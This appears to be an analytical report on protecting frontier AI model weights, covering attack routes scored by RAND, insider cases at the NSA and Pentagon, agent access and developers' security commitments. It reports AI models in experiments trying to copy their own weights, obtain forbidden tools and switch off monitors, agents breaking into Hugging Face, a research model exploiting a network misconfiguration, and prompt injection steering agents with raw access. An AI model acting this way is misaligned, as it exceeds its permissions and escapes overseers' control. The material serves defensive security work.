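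Agents could also make the remaining friction matter more. If they halve the time that researchers spend on everything except raw-access work, that work grows from 10 to 18 percent of the total. A 30 percent slowdown in it then adds 5.5 percent to the lab's total time instead of 3. OpenAI similarly says that the tasks agents can't do will become the bottlenecks. If agents can also do the raw-access work, this problem goes away, but the lab then has to trust them with the weights.

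Reviews are likely to become a bottleneck too. If 500 researchers each submit one new program a week and a review takes half an hour, the lab needs about six full-time reviewers. If agents help the researchers write four times as many programs, it needs 25. Output limits scale better than reviewed functions because the server can run unreviewed code as long as little data can leave.

The strictest rules for protecting know-how would rule out many of today's agents. At level 4, RAND bans AI coding assistants that don't run locally, partly because an assistant with access to all the code can reveal one team's secrets to another. A lab could run its own assistant inside each compartment, but each compartment would then need a copy of the assistant's weights.

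## Which routes to the weights stay open?

Keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access makes some kinds of theft much harder but does nothing to prevent others. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 routes to the weights, grouped into nine categories. Attackers have used the vast majority of these routes against real organizations.

The table below shows what happens to each route if a company fully carries out all three parts of the proposal, roughly as RAND describes them at SL3, and improves nothing else. A route counts as narrowed if it works through fewer people, devices or places, or if less data can leave through it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about yet. The placements are judgments based on RAND's descriptions, not RAND's own, and some are close calls.

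| Category | Removed or narrowed, and by which part | Left about as open as before |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Fewer people: known flaws with a fix, known flaws without a full fix, single zero-days | A large stock of zero-days |
| Stealing logins | Fewer people: tricking staff, guessing passwords, finding exposed passwords. Hardened interfaces: turning a foothold into wider access | None |
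| Undermining the access control system | None | Weak encryption or authentication, planted backdoors, flaws in the system's code, stolen master secrets |
| Going around the main security | Fewer copies: extra, less secure copies (**removed**), wrong settings. Hardened interfaces: alternative ways to log in | None |
| AI-specific attacks | Hardened interfaces: flaws in AI software, tampering with AI software or chips, working out the weights from answers | Prompts that make a model run code, training a rival on the answers |
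| Unusual access to data or networks | Fewer copies: wiretaps | Reaching disconnected networks, reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | Fewer copies: reaching the machines. Fewer people: planted devices, staff devices outside the office | Defeating locks and cameras, opening protected hardware, armed break-in, military takeover |
| Suppliers | Hardened interfaces: outside code. Fewer people: vendors with access | Services and equipment the company buys |
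| Recruiting or pressuring people | Fewer people: bribes and persuasion, extortion, placing a candidate | Leverage over the company, access that its leaders approve |

On this sorting, the measure removes one route, narrows 21 and leaves 16 unchanged. The shorter access list narrows 12 routes, hardened interfaces narrow six, and reducing copies narrows three and removes one.

Reducing the number of copies closes one route to the weights, the theft of a forgotten or badly protected copy. RAND's examples include an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs whose stolen laptop held records on 17.5 million people. The thief would have got only a laptop if the records had stayed on the department's servers. A company closes this route completely only if it finds every copy.

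The four routes through the access control system matter more after the number of copies and people with access is cut. An attacker who breaks the system that holds the access list can add an account to a list of 20 names as easily as to a list of 500. RAND expects only a few states to be able to break the underlying encryption, but flaws in the ordinary code around it are more common.

Sealed rooms have a similar weakness, because networks are hard to isolate perfectly. Operators of classified networks test whether their disconnected systems can communicate with the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year.

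A company can do little about some of the other routes, such as a military raid. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent armed soldiers into data centers across the country. An access list also doesn't protect the weights when the company's leaders approve the access, for instance because an investor has persuaded them to partner with another institution.

### Which attackers does the measure stop?

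RAND's experts scored each route from 1 to 5 by an attacker's chance of success. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. These are the scores for eight of the routes.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and persuasion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
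| Placing a candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Extra, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Prompts that make a model run code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Training a rival on the answers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

These numbers are for the most capable attacker in each class, targeting an average tech company with only the basic security of SL1. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. So the 4 for bribery means that a criminal gang would probably find somebody useful at a company that had done little to prevent bribery, not that the gang has a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting a frontier model by paying someone.

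The experts also disagreed a lot about routes that involve people, buildings and suppliers, and much less about ordinary hacking, so the scores for bribery and extortion are less reliable than the score for tricking staff into giving up a password.

To place a candidate at a company, an attacker has to train someone to get hired, which takes years and is beyond a criminal gang. A state can do it with fewer resources than it seems, because employers look for similar things in candidates, so it can train a promising engineer first and choose the target company later.

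The next table shows the number of routes on which each class of attacker scores 4 or 5, meaning a better than 60 percent chance of success against the average tech company. It splits these routes into the categories above. The attacker descriptions give RAND's upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | Size of the operation | Routes scoring 4 or 5 | Removed or narrowed | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
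| OC1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OC2 | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | 29 | 20 | 9 |

The measure helps most against OC3, the class of criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees. It narrows 11 of their 13 best routes, including bribery and extortion. A gang that wants money can also switch to another target when one becomes difficult. Against OC1 and OC2, a company gets most of the protection it needs by installing software updates promptly and improving login security.

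Reducing copies and access helps less against OC4 than the table suggests, because a leading state can run more than 100 operations of this size every year. If a company's combined defenses leave each operation a 10 percent chance of success, a state that makes ten independent attempts has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Reducing copies and access cannot by itself stop an OC5 attacker, who has enough money and time to use even the routes it narrows. A budget of $1 billion comes to $2 million per person if 500 people have access, and $50 million per person if 20 do.

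An OC5 attacker can also ignore the list and use one of the nine routes that the measure leaves open. If other defenses cut the chance of success on each route to 20 percent, and the routes are independent, the attacker still has an 87 percent chance of succeeding on at least one. Each success may be only one step toward stealing the weights, so this is not the chance of theft. But the high chance of some success explains why RAND wants several independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

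### Who can reach the weights without being on the list?

An access list normally names the researchers and engineers who use the weights, but other people can get to the weights through the systems that protect them.

**System administrators** run the servers, and some can read anything on them. RAND's experts warned about "break glass" access, which lets someone get past the normal controls in an emergency or for legal reasons. A few people in operations or the legal department may hold every relevant encryption key. This route especially worries RAND because it bypasses many other defenses and some of these departments know little about technology and are easier to attack.

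**People who edit the interface code** can change what the interface lets out. An engineer without permission to read the weights could add a function that returns them. RAND therefore considers changing any code that can access the weights, or any settings that affect security, to be as sensitive as reading the weights directly.

**Staff of suppliers and cloud companies** may be able to reach the machines or the software that runs on them. Suppliers outside the technology industry can also give attackers a way in. Hackers got into the American retailer Target through a company that serviced its heating and air conditioning, and then reached its customers' payment data.

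People outside the official list can easily outnumber those on it. Suppose a company limits raw access to 20 researchers, but 15 administrators, ten interface engineers, five holders of emergency keys and 30 cloud employees could also get the weights. That makes 80 people, and by the leak formula the risk is almost four times as high as the company thinks.

The company can reduce this number too by splitting emergency keys so that no one person holds a whole one, requiring a second person to approve code changes, and setting off an alarm whenever somebody uses emergency access. But it has to count these people first, and an audit limited to people with permission to open the file will miss most of them.

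### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

People have publicly disagreed about whether Anthropic's security standard covers staff at the cloud companies that run its models. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards different models need, Anthropic promised strong protection against groups including criminals, corporate espionage teams and employees without access to the systems that process the weights. It did not promise this for "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have access to these systems or can request it.

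Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run such systems for Anthropic. A critic argued that managers at these companies can get to the machines, and that an executive who wanted the weights could send a skilled team to take them. This would be corporate espionage, which the standard covered, so the critic concluded that Anthropic was violating its own policy. The critic thought such a theft was unlikely, and guessed that there was a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

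An Anthropic employee replied that "insider" naturally includes anyone authorized to access the weights, even at a partner company, and doubted that thousands of people at the partners had such access. On this reading, cloud staff who can touch the machines but aren't authorized to access the weights are outsiders, so the standard covers them. The employee believed Anthropic was well protected against them, and added that the main concern for models this capable was individuals and small terrorist groups. The employee also offered to push for clearer wording.

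Other people thought the scenario far-fetched because the theft would be a serious crime and a cloud company would lose far more from getting caught than it could gain. One of them pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in this design. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

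Anthropic's defenders are probably right that no cloud company's leadership will order a theft. A more likely thief is a single technician at the cloud company who secretly works for a foreign state, and participants in the argument hardly discussed that case.

The critic has the better argument about counting. Under the critic's reading of the policy, about 50 to 100 people would be sophisticated insiders. If the term covers everyone who can physically reach the machines, the critic's estimate rises to 2,000 or 3,000. A company that says how many people have access should say which group it means, because the two groups need different defenses. Interfaces and two-person rules restrain people who have permission to use the weights. Stopping someone who tampers with the machines requires hardware that resists physical attack, which current AI chips seem to lack.

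### A break-in that did not reach the weights

An intrusion made public in October 2026 tested the separation between an AI company's office software and its models. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting team, ran AI agents against Anthropic under the company's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find flaws. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agents got into business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours.

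The fullest account of Cathedral's breach of Anthropic's internal systems is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's. According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days attacking the company's own software without success, then turned to commercial tools that many companies use for sales and administration. Cathedral's agents reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and internal chats about advanced models. They did not reach the weights, the code of the AI systems, or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

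Cathedral called this a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the program's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. He thought the problems were real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, although many companies struggle with this.

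The result mildly supports keeping weights separate from other company systems. An intruder got into the sales, personnel and IT systems, but the weights were stored elsewhere. At a company where researchers keep copies of the weights on ordinary servers, the same intruder might have found a copy.

However, it was an easy test. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it tried to get from the business systems to the weights. A spy agency would have stayed quiet and kept going for months. It could also have used the stolen salary details and internal chats to learn who works on the best models and who is unhappy, which a recruiter needs to know when the access list is short and secret.

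The speed of the break-in also suggests that some of RAND's scores are out of date. In 2024 its experts gave OC2, a lone professional with $10,000, at most a 20 percent chance of getting in through a vendor. Cathedral's agents needed less than 12 hours, though Cathedral is a company of specialists, so comparing it with OC2 isn't fair. If AI agents let small groups attack like large ones, companies will need SL3 protections against attackers RAND put in OC2.

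### AI agents hold access too

Companies also let software access the weights. The program that loads a model onto thousands of chips and the program that makes backups must both be able to read them at any hour. These automated accounts often have permanent permissions, which RAND's SL3 benchmark forbids for people. Researchers now also run AI agents, which usually have the permissions of the person who started them.

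Limiting access to a few people gives little protection if each of them runs dozens of agents that can also reach the weights. Suppose 20 researchers have raw access and each runs 50 agents. The weights then have 1,020 users. If every agent has its own account with RAND's sample quota of one gigabyte a month, the agents could take out a terabyte, the entire model, in a month. The company should therefore give each researcher one quota that also covers all of their agents.

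*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organizations should treat AI models with privileged access as potential insiders. The paper is about US government agencies, whose insider-threat programs mostly define an insider as a person and so may not cover AI agents. In experiments, models have tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, get tools they were not allowed to use, and switch off the systems that monitored them. The researchers caution that models may not behave this way in real use.

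But after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, developers can't simply assume that agents will stay within their permissions.

An agent without any goals of its own may still do harm, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them. RAND gave amateurs and lone professionals almost no chance of bribing an employee, but scored them 2 and 3 for using prompts to make a model run code. So when a company gives an agent raw access, an attacker who could never have recruited a researcher may be able to manipulate the researcher's agent instead.

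Small risks also add up across many agents. If each of the 1,000 agents has a one in a million chance per day of following a malicious instruction, the company has a 22 percent chance of at least one such event in a working year of 250 days. The one in a million rate is invented, but a company with this many agents needs the real rate to be very low.

If 1,000 agents run on the same model, they share its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one will probably work on most of them, whereas a trick that works on one employee may fail on the next. This difference is important for access to weights, even though Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. Because of these shared weaknesses, a two-person rule gives little protection if the same model both requests and approves an action, so at least one of the approvers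 should be a person.

Agents also have advantages over people. Nobody can bribe them or threaten their families, and a company can record everything they do. A lab could reduce the number of people with access to the weights by letting a few closely monitored agents work on them while researchers see only the results. This is safer only if the agents have narrower permissions than the people they replace. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the role it will have, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if the tests and monitoring fail.

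The simplest rule is to give no agent raw access to the weights by default. Most agents write code or run experiments, and they can use the same reviewed functions as everyone else. The few agents and automated accounts that need raw access should appear on the access list by name, each with an expiry date and a person responsible for it.

### Copying a model without its weights

Keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people access them does not stop distillation (training a new model on another model's answers), because a rival can collect the answers through the same interface that paying customers use.

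A distilled model imitates the original and will usually be worse, particularly on tasks that the questions didn't cover. The rival also still has to pay for training, whereas a thief with the weights gets the exact model at once. In 2024 RAND's experts scored distillation at no more than 2 for attackers up to OC4 and 3 for OC5, but most said they were very unsure about attacks specific to AI. American agencies have since alleged large distillation campaigns, which suggest that some companies consider the imitation worth having.

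RAND suggests limiting how fast each account can get answers. This does little by itself, because a rival can use many accounts. If a rival wants ten billion tokens of answers and each account can receive 100 tokens per second, one account would need more than three years, but 1,000 accounts would need only about 28 hours. RAND therefore also wants companies to look for unusual patterns across all users, such as many new accounts starting to ask similar questions. A company can close this route completely only by not selling the model to the public.

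A rival can also try to recover the weights by querying the model, but this has worked only for small parts of large models. It could instead steal the know-how and train its own model. RAND's experts considered stealing know-how through people highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

Rivals can catch up without stealing anything. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it gets cheaper as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more and more groups find it worth acquiring. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a model that costs $200 million to train today would cost about $22 million in two years and $7 million in three, even without cheaper chips.

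Protecting the weights keeps a capability from others only for a limited time. Reducing copies and access matters most in a model's first year or two, when stealing it is still far cheaper than building an equivalent.

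## What happened when other organizations cut access to secrets?

No AI company appears to have published how its security changed after it shortened an access list. Intelligence agencies, armed forces and the people who look after the internet's most important keys have tried similar measures, and some of the results are public. These cases are useful only as analogies. They don't measure the effect of the cuts, because nobody ran the same organization with and without them, and undiscovered thefts don't appear in any record.

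The secrets also differ from weights in ways that affect what carries over.

| Secret | Size | How often it is in use | What the owner can do after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence documents | A few pages each, which people can photograph or remember | Daily, by many readers | Change plans or end an operation |
| Hacking tools | Small programs | During operations | Warn software makers, who can fix the flaws |
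| The internet's root signing key | About 256 bytes | About four times a year | Replace the key |
| Weights | About a terabyte | Constantly, on thousands of chips | Very little |

### The NSA after Snowden

Edward Snowden was a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA) and one of about 1,000 system administrators who helped run its networks. Between August 2012 and May 2013, he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, according to a 2016 audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General.

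The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, soon announced measures similar to those proposed for model weights. The Fiscal Times reported that the agency would cut the number of its administrators by about 90 percent, largely by automating their work. Alexander also told Congress that the agency was working on a two-person rule for administrators and a way to stop people from taking data out, according to the hearing transcript, *House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing*.

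If each administrator had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking, cutting their number from 1,000 to 100 would lower the chance of at least one leak from 63 percent to 9.5 percent.

The NSA already kept some access lists short. At the same hearing, its deputy director said that only 22 people could approve a phone number for searching the agency's database of call records, and that they had approved fewer than 300 numbers in 2012. Snowden exposed the program but isn't known to have taken the call records themselves. This mildly supports the idea that a narrow interface protects the data behind it, although Snowden may not have wanted the records.

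Even a short list of people can be hard to count. The deputy director said that seven senior officials could approve sharing this program's information about Americans. Alexander then explained that ten people held those seven positions.

### Did the NSA carry out its plan?

The NSA drew up 40 security measures after the leak and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34. The inspector general's staff checked seven that dealt with privileged access, meaning more access than ordinary work requires. They found that the agency had carried out two, partly carried out two more, and failed at the other three, including the two meant to reduce the number of people with access.

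In the summer of 2013, the NSA took privileged access away from some of its users and made them ask for it back by email. It then reported that it had reduced the number of privileged users. Auditors repeatedly asked how many there were before and after the change, but the agency couldn't tell them because it had kept the original list in a spreadsheet it no longer had. Once people started to re-enroll, the number of privileged users rose steadily.

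The agency did no better with its data transfer agents, the staff who may use removable media such as USB drives to move data on or off a system. It didn't know how many it had before the leak because its only list, kept manually, had become corrupted. In early 2014 it made everyone who wanted the role apply. It compared the number of applications with an unsupported estimate of the earlier total, called the difference a reduction, and marked the task as complete. The number of approved agents grew for the next year.

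The government redacted the figures in the published audit, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA cut the number of its administrators by 90 percent. If it did, the cut didn't lead to a lasting fall in the number of privileged users, a wider group.

The two-person rule also took a long time to put in place. In July 2013, Alexander said the agency had adopted the rule but had some 15,000 sites to fix, according to the security expert Bruce Schneier in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*. In 2016, the auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. Six years after the leak, an inspector general was still reporting data centers without proper two-person controls (Defense One, 2019).

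NSA managers said that they had acted urgently, that several layers of defense had significantly reduced the risk, and that no agency can eliminate it. The inspector general agreed that the risk had fallen somewhat, but blamed the failures on the lack of a strategy for carrying out the measures and checking the results. A senior NSA technology official told the auditors that the agency had cared more about taking action than about working out which risks to reduce.

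This part of the case applies well to AI companies, which can lose count of their permissions just as easily. The benefit of a one-time purge also fades. Suppose a lab cuts its access list from 300 people to 20, then approves two requests a week and never removes anyone. After a year the list has 124 names. If each person poses a 0.1 percent risk, the total risk has risen from 2.0 to about 12 percent. Permissions that expire would prevent this, as long as renewal isn't automatic.

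A company can make large cuts to access. *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (Route Fifty, 2013) reports that the technology firm Unisys discovered it had more than 100 administrators for its Microsoft systems and reduced the number to fewer than 15. Unisys had a much easier job than the NSA, since it was dealing with one set of systems and knew how many people it was starting with. A lab's access list for weights is probably closer in size to Unisys's list than to the NSA's. But the lab would also have to count cloud staff and automated accounts, which Unisys may not have done.

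Schneier warned in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person rules can double personnel costs, though he also called limiting the number of trusted people the best defense. Having fewer trusted people can help pay for pairing them. If the NSA had really gone from 1,000 administrators to 100 and made them work in pairs, it would have needed about 200, a fifth of the original number. The automation that replaced the other 800 would also have needed protection, because software that does an administrator's job has an administrator's access.

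### What the NSA lost afterwards

Two insiders who had started stealing before Snowden's leak carried on after it.

Nghia Pho was a developer in the NSA unit that breaks into foreign computer networks. He took top secret material home, on paper and in digital form, from 2010 until March 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*. For almost two years of that period, the agency was supposedly tightening its controls. Prosecutors said that Pho's actions forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives, at great cost.

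Harold Martin, a contractor, admitted to stealing and keeping secret government material from the late 1990s until August 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison* describes documents in his home and car. Martin had worked at several agencies, so some of the later thefts may not have been from the NSA. At sentencing, the judge acknowledged that there was no evidence he had meant to pass the material on, as DW's *Ex-NSA contractor jailed over stolen data* (2019) reported.

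Neither case can fairly be blamed on a failure to cut the number of administrators. Pho was a developer on highly classified projects and would probably have stayed on any sensible access list. Controls on what left the building should have stopped both of them, but the NSA's controls evidently missed a great deal of paper and data. Such controls should work better for weights, because an output limit can hold back a terabyte but not a few secret pages.

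In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. Hacking tools resemble model weights more than documents do, because a thief can use them directly. Four people told Reuters (2016) that the leading theory early in the investigation was that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. If that is right, the agency lost the tools through a stray copy, and limiting the number of administrators would not have prevented it.

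However, the theory may be wrong. After 15 months, officials still didn't know whether they were dealing with a hack, an insider or both, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Security breach and spilled secrets have shaken the N.S.A. to its core*. An organization that can't tell how it lost something doesn't know which controls to fix. That is a good reason to keep a record of every copy, even if the record doesn't prevent a theft.

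### The Discord leak

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared secret intelligence on the chat platform Discord until his arrest in April 2023, and later pleaded guilty. Time reported that he was a junior IT worker with access to the US government's network for top secret intelligence.

Accounts differ on whether Teixeira needed this access. CNN (2023) reported that his job required him to be able to see the intelligence. But the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure* lists, among the indirect causes, a habit of confusing access to a classified system with a need to know what is on it. Both could be true, because someone who maintains a network may need to log in to it but usually has no reason to read the intelligence reports it carries.

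The same confusion could easily happen at an AI company, where the people who run the servers need the model to work but don't need to read its weights. The Air National Guard had no simple way to let Teixeira fix the system while hiding the documents from him. An AI company has a better chance, because confidential computing can let staff run the servers without being able to read the weights, as long as they don't tamper with the hardware.

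After the leak, the Pentagon's Joint Staff removed people from the distribution lists for its highly classified daily briefings. The Pentagon also carried out a 45-day review, and the plans that followed included officers to control top secret material, an office for insider threats, and a central system for tracking secure rooms, according to CBS News. So in 2023 the Pentagon was still working on a central record of where its secrets were, which the weights proposal puts first. A senior official told The Washington Times (2023) that the department was no longer dealing with only a few facilities.

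The Pentagon doesn't appear to have said how many names it removed, so outsiders can't estimate how much the risk fell. Officials said they had tried to limit access without impeding the necessary flow of information, according to Inside Defense's *DOD working new information security policies following leak*.

Teixeira's unit might have been able to stop him without a shorter access list. His superiors had recorded several occasions on which he looked at intelligence he didn't need, which was enough to take his access away, but the Air Force found that people in the unit failed to take proper action. A short list makes such follow-up easier. If each person with access sets off one false alarm a month, a lab with 500 people on its list has 6,000 false alarms a year to investigate, while a lab with 20 has 240.

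### A key that comes out four times a year

The strictest access controls in everyday use may be those on the root key of the domain name system, which turns names like example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that an address is genuine. The chain of signatures leads back to this single key, so someone who stole it could help forge addresses for any site whose visitors rely on these checks.

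Almost nobody can get near the DNS root key, which is kept in hardware security modules, the tamperproof boxes on which RAND modeled its sealed devices for weights. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), staff turn the modules on only under strict procedures, and the modules never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone tampers with them.

People use the key at a formal ceremony, which CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes. A month or two beforehand, the company Verisign prepares a file of the public keys that the root of the system will use in the next calendar quarter. It sends the file to ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's names. At the ceremony, the device signs the keys while ICANN and Verisign staff, outside auditors and trusted members of the internet community watch.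 Fourteen community representatives volunteered for the first ceremony in 2010, according to CircleID's *First DNSSEC Key Ceremony for the Root Zone Held Today* (2010).

Insiders could still use the key despite the boxes and witnesses. ICANN must be able to use the key in an emergency, so it stores the device and the smart cards that activate it at the same site. The Internet Society explains that staff could drill open the deposit boxes, tear the tamper-evident bags and use the cards. So an important purpose of the ceremony is to check that nobody has done this since the last one.

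No theft of the root key has become public since 2010. That is encouraging, but the key is easier to protect than weights are. It is tiny, so a small sealed box can store it and perform every operation that requires it. A terabyte of weights is about four billion times as large. The key is also used only for signing, while researchers constantly want to do new things with a model.

Frequency of use is an even bigger problem. If the company with 6,250 production replicas has to reload the weights on each one once a week, it does 325,000 loadings a year. It can't hold a ceremony for each loading, so it has to automate the process, and whoever controls the automation can access the weights.

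Ceremonies are still practical for rare events. A lab could hold one when it moves a finished model out of the training network, loads it at a new data center, or unlocks an encrypted backup. A lab that releases four models a year and loads each one at three data centers would need 12 loading ceremonies. If eight people each spent a day on every ceremony, the total would be 96 working days a year, less than half of one employee's time.

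AI labs could also use outside witnesses. Auditors who visited every quarter could compare the number of authorized copies with the number they found, and check the seals on backups. They would have caught the NSA's missing spreadsheet fairly quickly. But finding a broken seal would help a lab less than it would help ICANN, because ICANN can replace a stolen root key, and the old one eventually becomes useless, while a lab can't recall a stolen model.

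### When secrecy keeps out the wrong people

The attacks of September 11, 2001 are the best-known example of the harm that restricting information can do. Two of the hijackers on the plane that hit the Pentagon were Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. By March 2000 the CIA knew that al-Hazmi, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had flown to Los Angeles and that al-Mihdhar, his associate, had an American visa. The agency didn't get them onto a watchlist until late August 2001. An FBI agent investigating an earlier al-Qaeda bombing then asked to join the search for al-Mihdhar, but colleagues refused because they believed the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations forbade it.

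The 9/11 Commission concluded in its 2004 final report that the FBI staff had misunderstood the rules and that the agent could have joined the search. It also thought that detaining the two men might have derailed the plot. Here, people's exaggerated idea of the restriction did more damage than the restriction itself. The same mistake could happen at a lab if safety researchers hear that the weights are off limits and drop an experiment they could have run through an approved interface. To avoid this, the lab should tell people what they can still do and give them someone to ask.

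In another way, the case is closer to OpenAI's tenting than to limits on weights. Investigators needed to combine facts that different agencies held, and people don't learn facts of that kind by reading a file of weights.

The 9/11 Commission criticized the intelligence agencies' "need-to-know" culture and wanted more sharing. NSA managers told the inspector general in 2016 that the move toward a "need to share" had changed how their computer systems had to work. Wider sharing probably helped give people like Snowden and Teixeira access to more documents, although neither case proves it. If a lab makes its rules so strict that its researchers push back and it opens everything up again, it could end up with the same problem.

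The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, divided information so strictly that most of its workers didn't know what they were making. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, laboratory director Robert Oppenheimer insisted on freer discussion between groups because the work would otherwise go too slowly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team there, gave the Soviet Union detailed information on the design of the plutonium bomb and confessed only in 1950.

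A smaller circle would probably still have included Fuchs, because the project needed his work on the bomb. His case is a strong warning against relying on a short access list alone, especially when a foreign state badly wants the secret. But no two-person rule would have stopped Fuchs, because he could remember what he learned and write it down later, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

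## What do developers and regulators require in 2026?

The biggest AI developers now publish documents describing their security, as California requires. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have to send theirs to the EU's AI Office. The law leaves developers a lot of freedom over what to promise, and their promises vary widely on copies of the weights, the people who can access them, and the interfaces to them.

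### What the companies promise

In May 2025, Anthropic placed a new model under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), one of the more detailed accounts a developer has published, describes more than 100 security controls. Two people have to authorize access to the weights, staff computers run only approved software, and the systems that hold the weights have limits on outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic did not publish the bandwidth limits. It called them preliminary and expected to lower them until even an intruder deep inside its systems would struggle to take the weights out unnoticed.

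OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) on May 28 to satisfy both California and EU requirements. The framework lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by several people as protections for unreleased weights. OpenAI limits interface access to the weights to authorized staff and regularly reviews who has that access. It also restricts outgoing connections by default for programs that run the models.

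The wording gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. "Rate limited" interface access could mean a cap on requests or on bytes, and only a cap on bytes reliably stops someone from copying the file slowly. OpenAI also writes that the granting of access "may be monitored and logged", which doesn't commit it to doing either. It describes the list as non-exhaustive, so it may have measures that aren't listed.

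OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, 2026, is mostly about keeping models from escaping rather than preventing theft. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without live internet access, has teams of models try to break out, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. The measures EconoTimes describes do not include a count of copies of the weights or of people who can access them.

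Network barriers can also fail because of configuration errors, which a thief could exploit. OpenAI's monitors detected that a research model had used such an error to get limited internet access, which led to the pause in September.

The other three companies make less detailed commitments. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) recommends security levels roughly in line with RAND's, with higher levels for more dangerous abilities. For example, it recommends about SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) limits access to a core research team for high-risk models and to a small number of experts for critical ones. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes the company's security as sufficient to stop a motivated thief who isn't working for a state.

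| Company | Tracking copies | Limiting people | Hardening interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Monitors access to the weights | Two people authorize access | Limits on outgoing bandwidth |
| OpenAI | Monitoring and logs | Authorized staff, approval by several people, regular reviews | Rate limits, restricted outgoing connections |
| Google DeepMind | Through RAND's levels | Through RAND's levels | Through RAND's levels |
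| Meta | No specific promise | A core team, or a small number of experts | General protection against theft |
| xAI | No specific promise | No specific promise | General protection against theft |

None of these documents, which date from 2025 and 2026, gives the number of people who can read the weights, the number of copies, or the size of an output limit. Google's comes closest, because it refers to RAND's SL3, which suggests limits on how many people have access. But Google promises only rough alignment with RAND's levels, so it could reasonably claim to meet SL3 while giving more people access than RAND suggests. A company may also do more than it writes down.

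### Why does nobody publish a number?

Developers may avoid specific limits partly because California's law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. A company that promises to let no more than 20 people read the weights breaks that promise when it adds a 21st, but if it promises only "appropriate" access controls, it can add 100 people without clearly breaking its promise.

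Security is a weaker reason for not disclosing how many people have access. Their names would be very useful to someone trying to recruit an insider, but an attacker would learn little from the total. A company that still considers the total too sensitive to publish could give it to a regulator privately.

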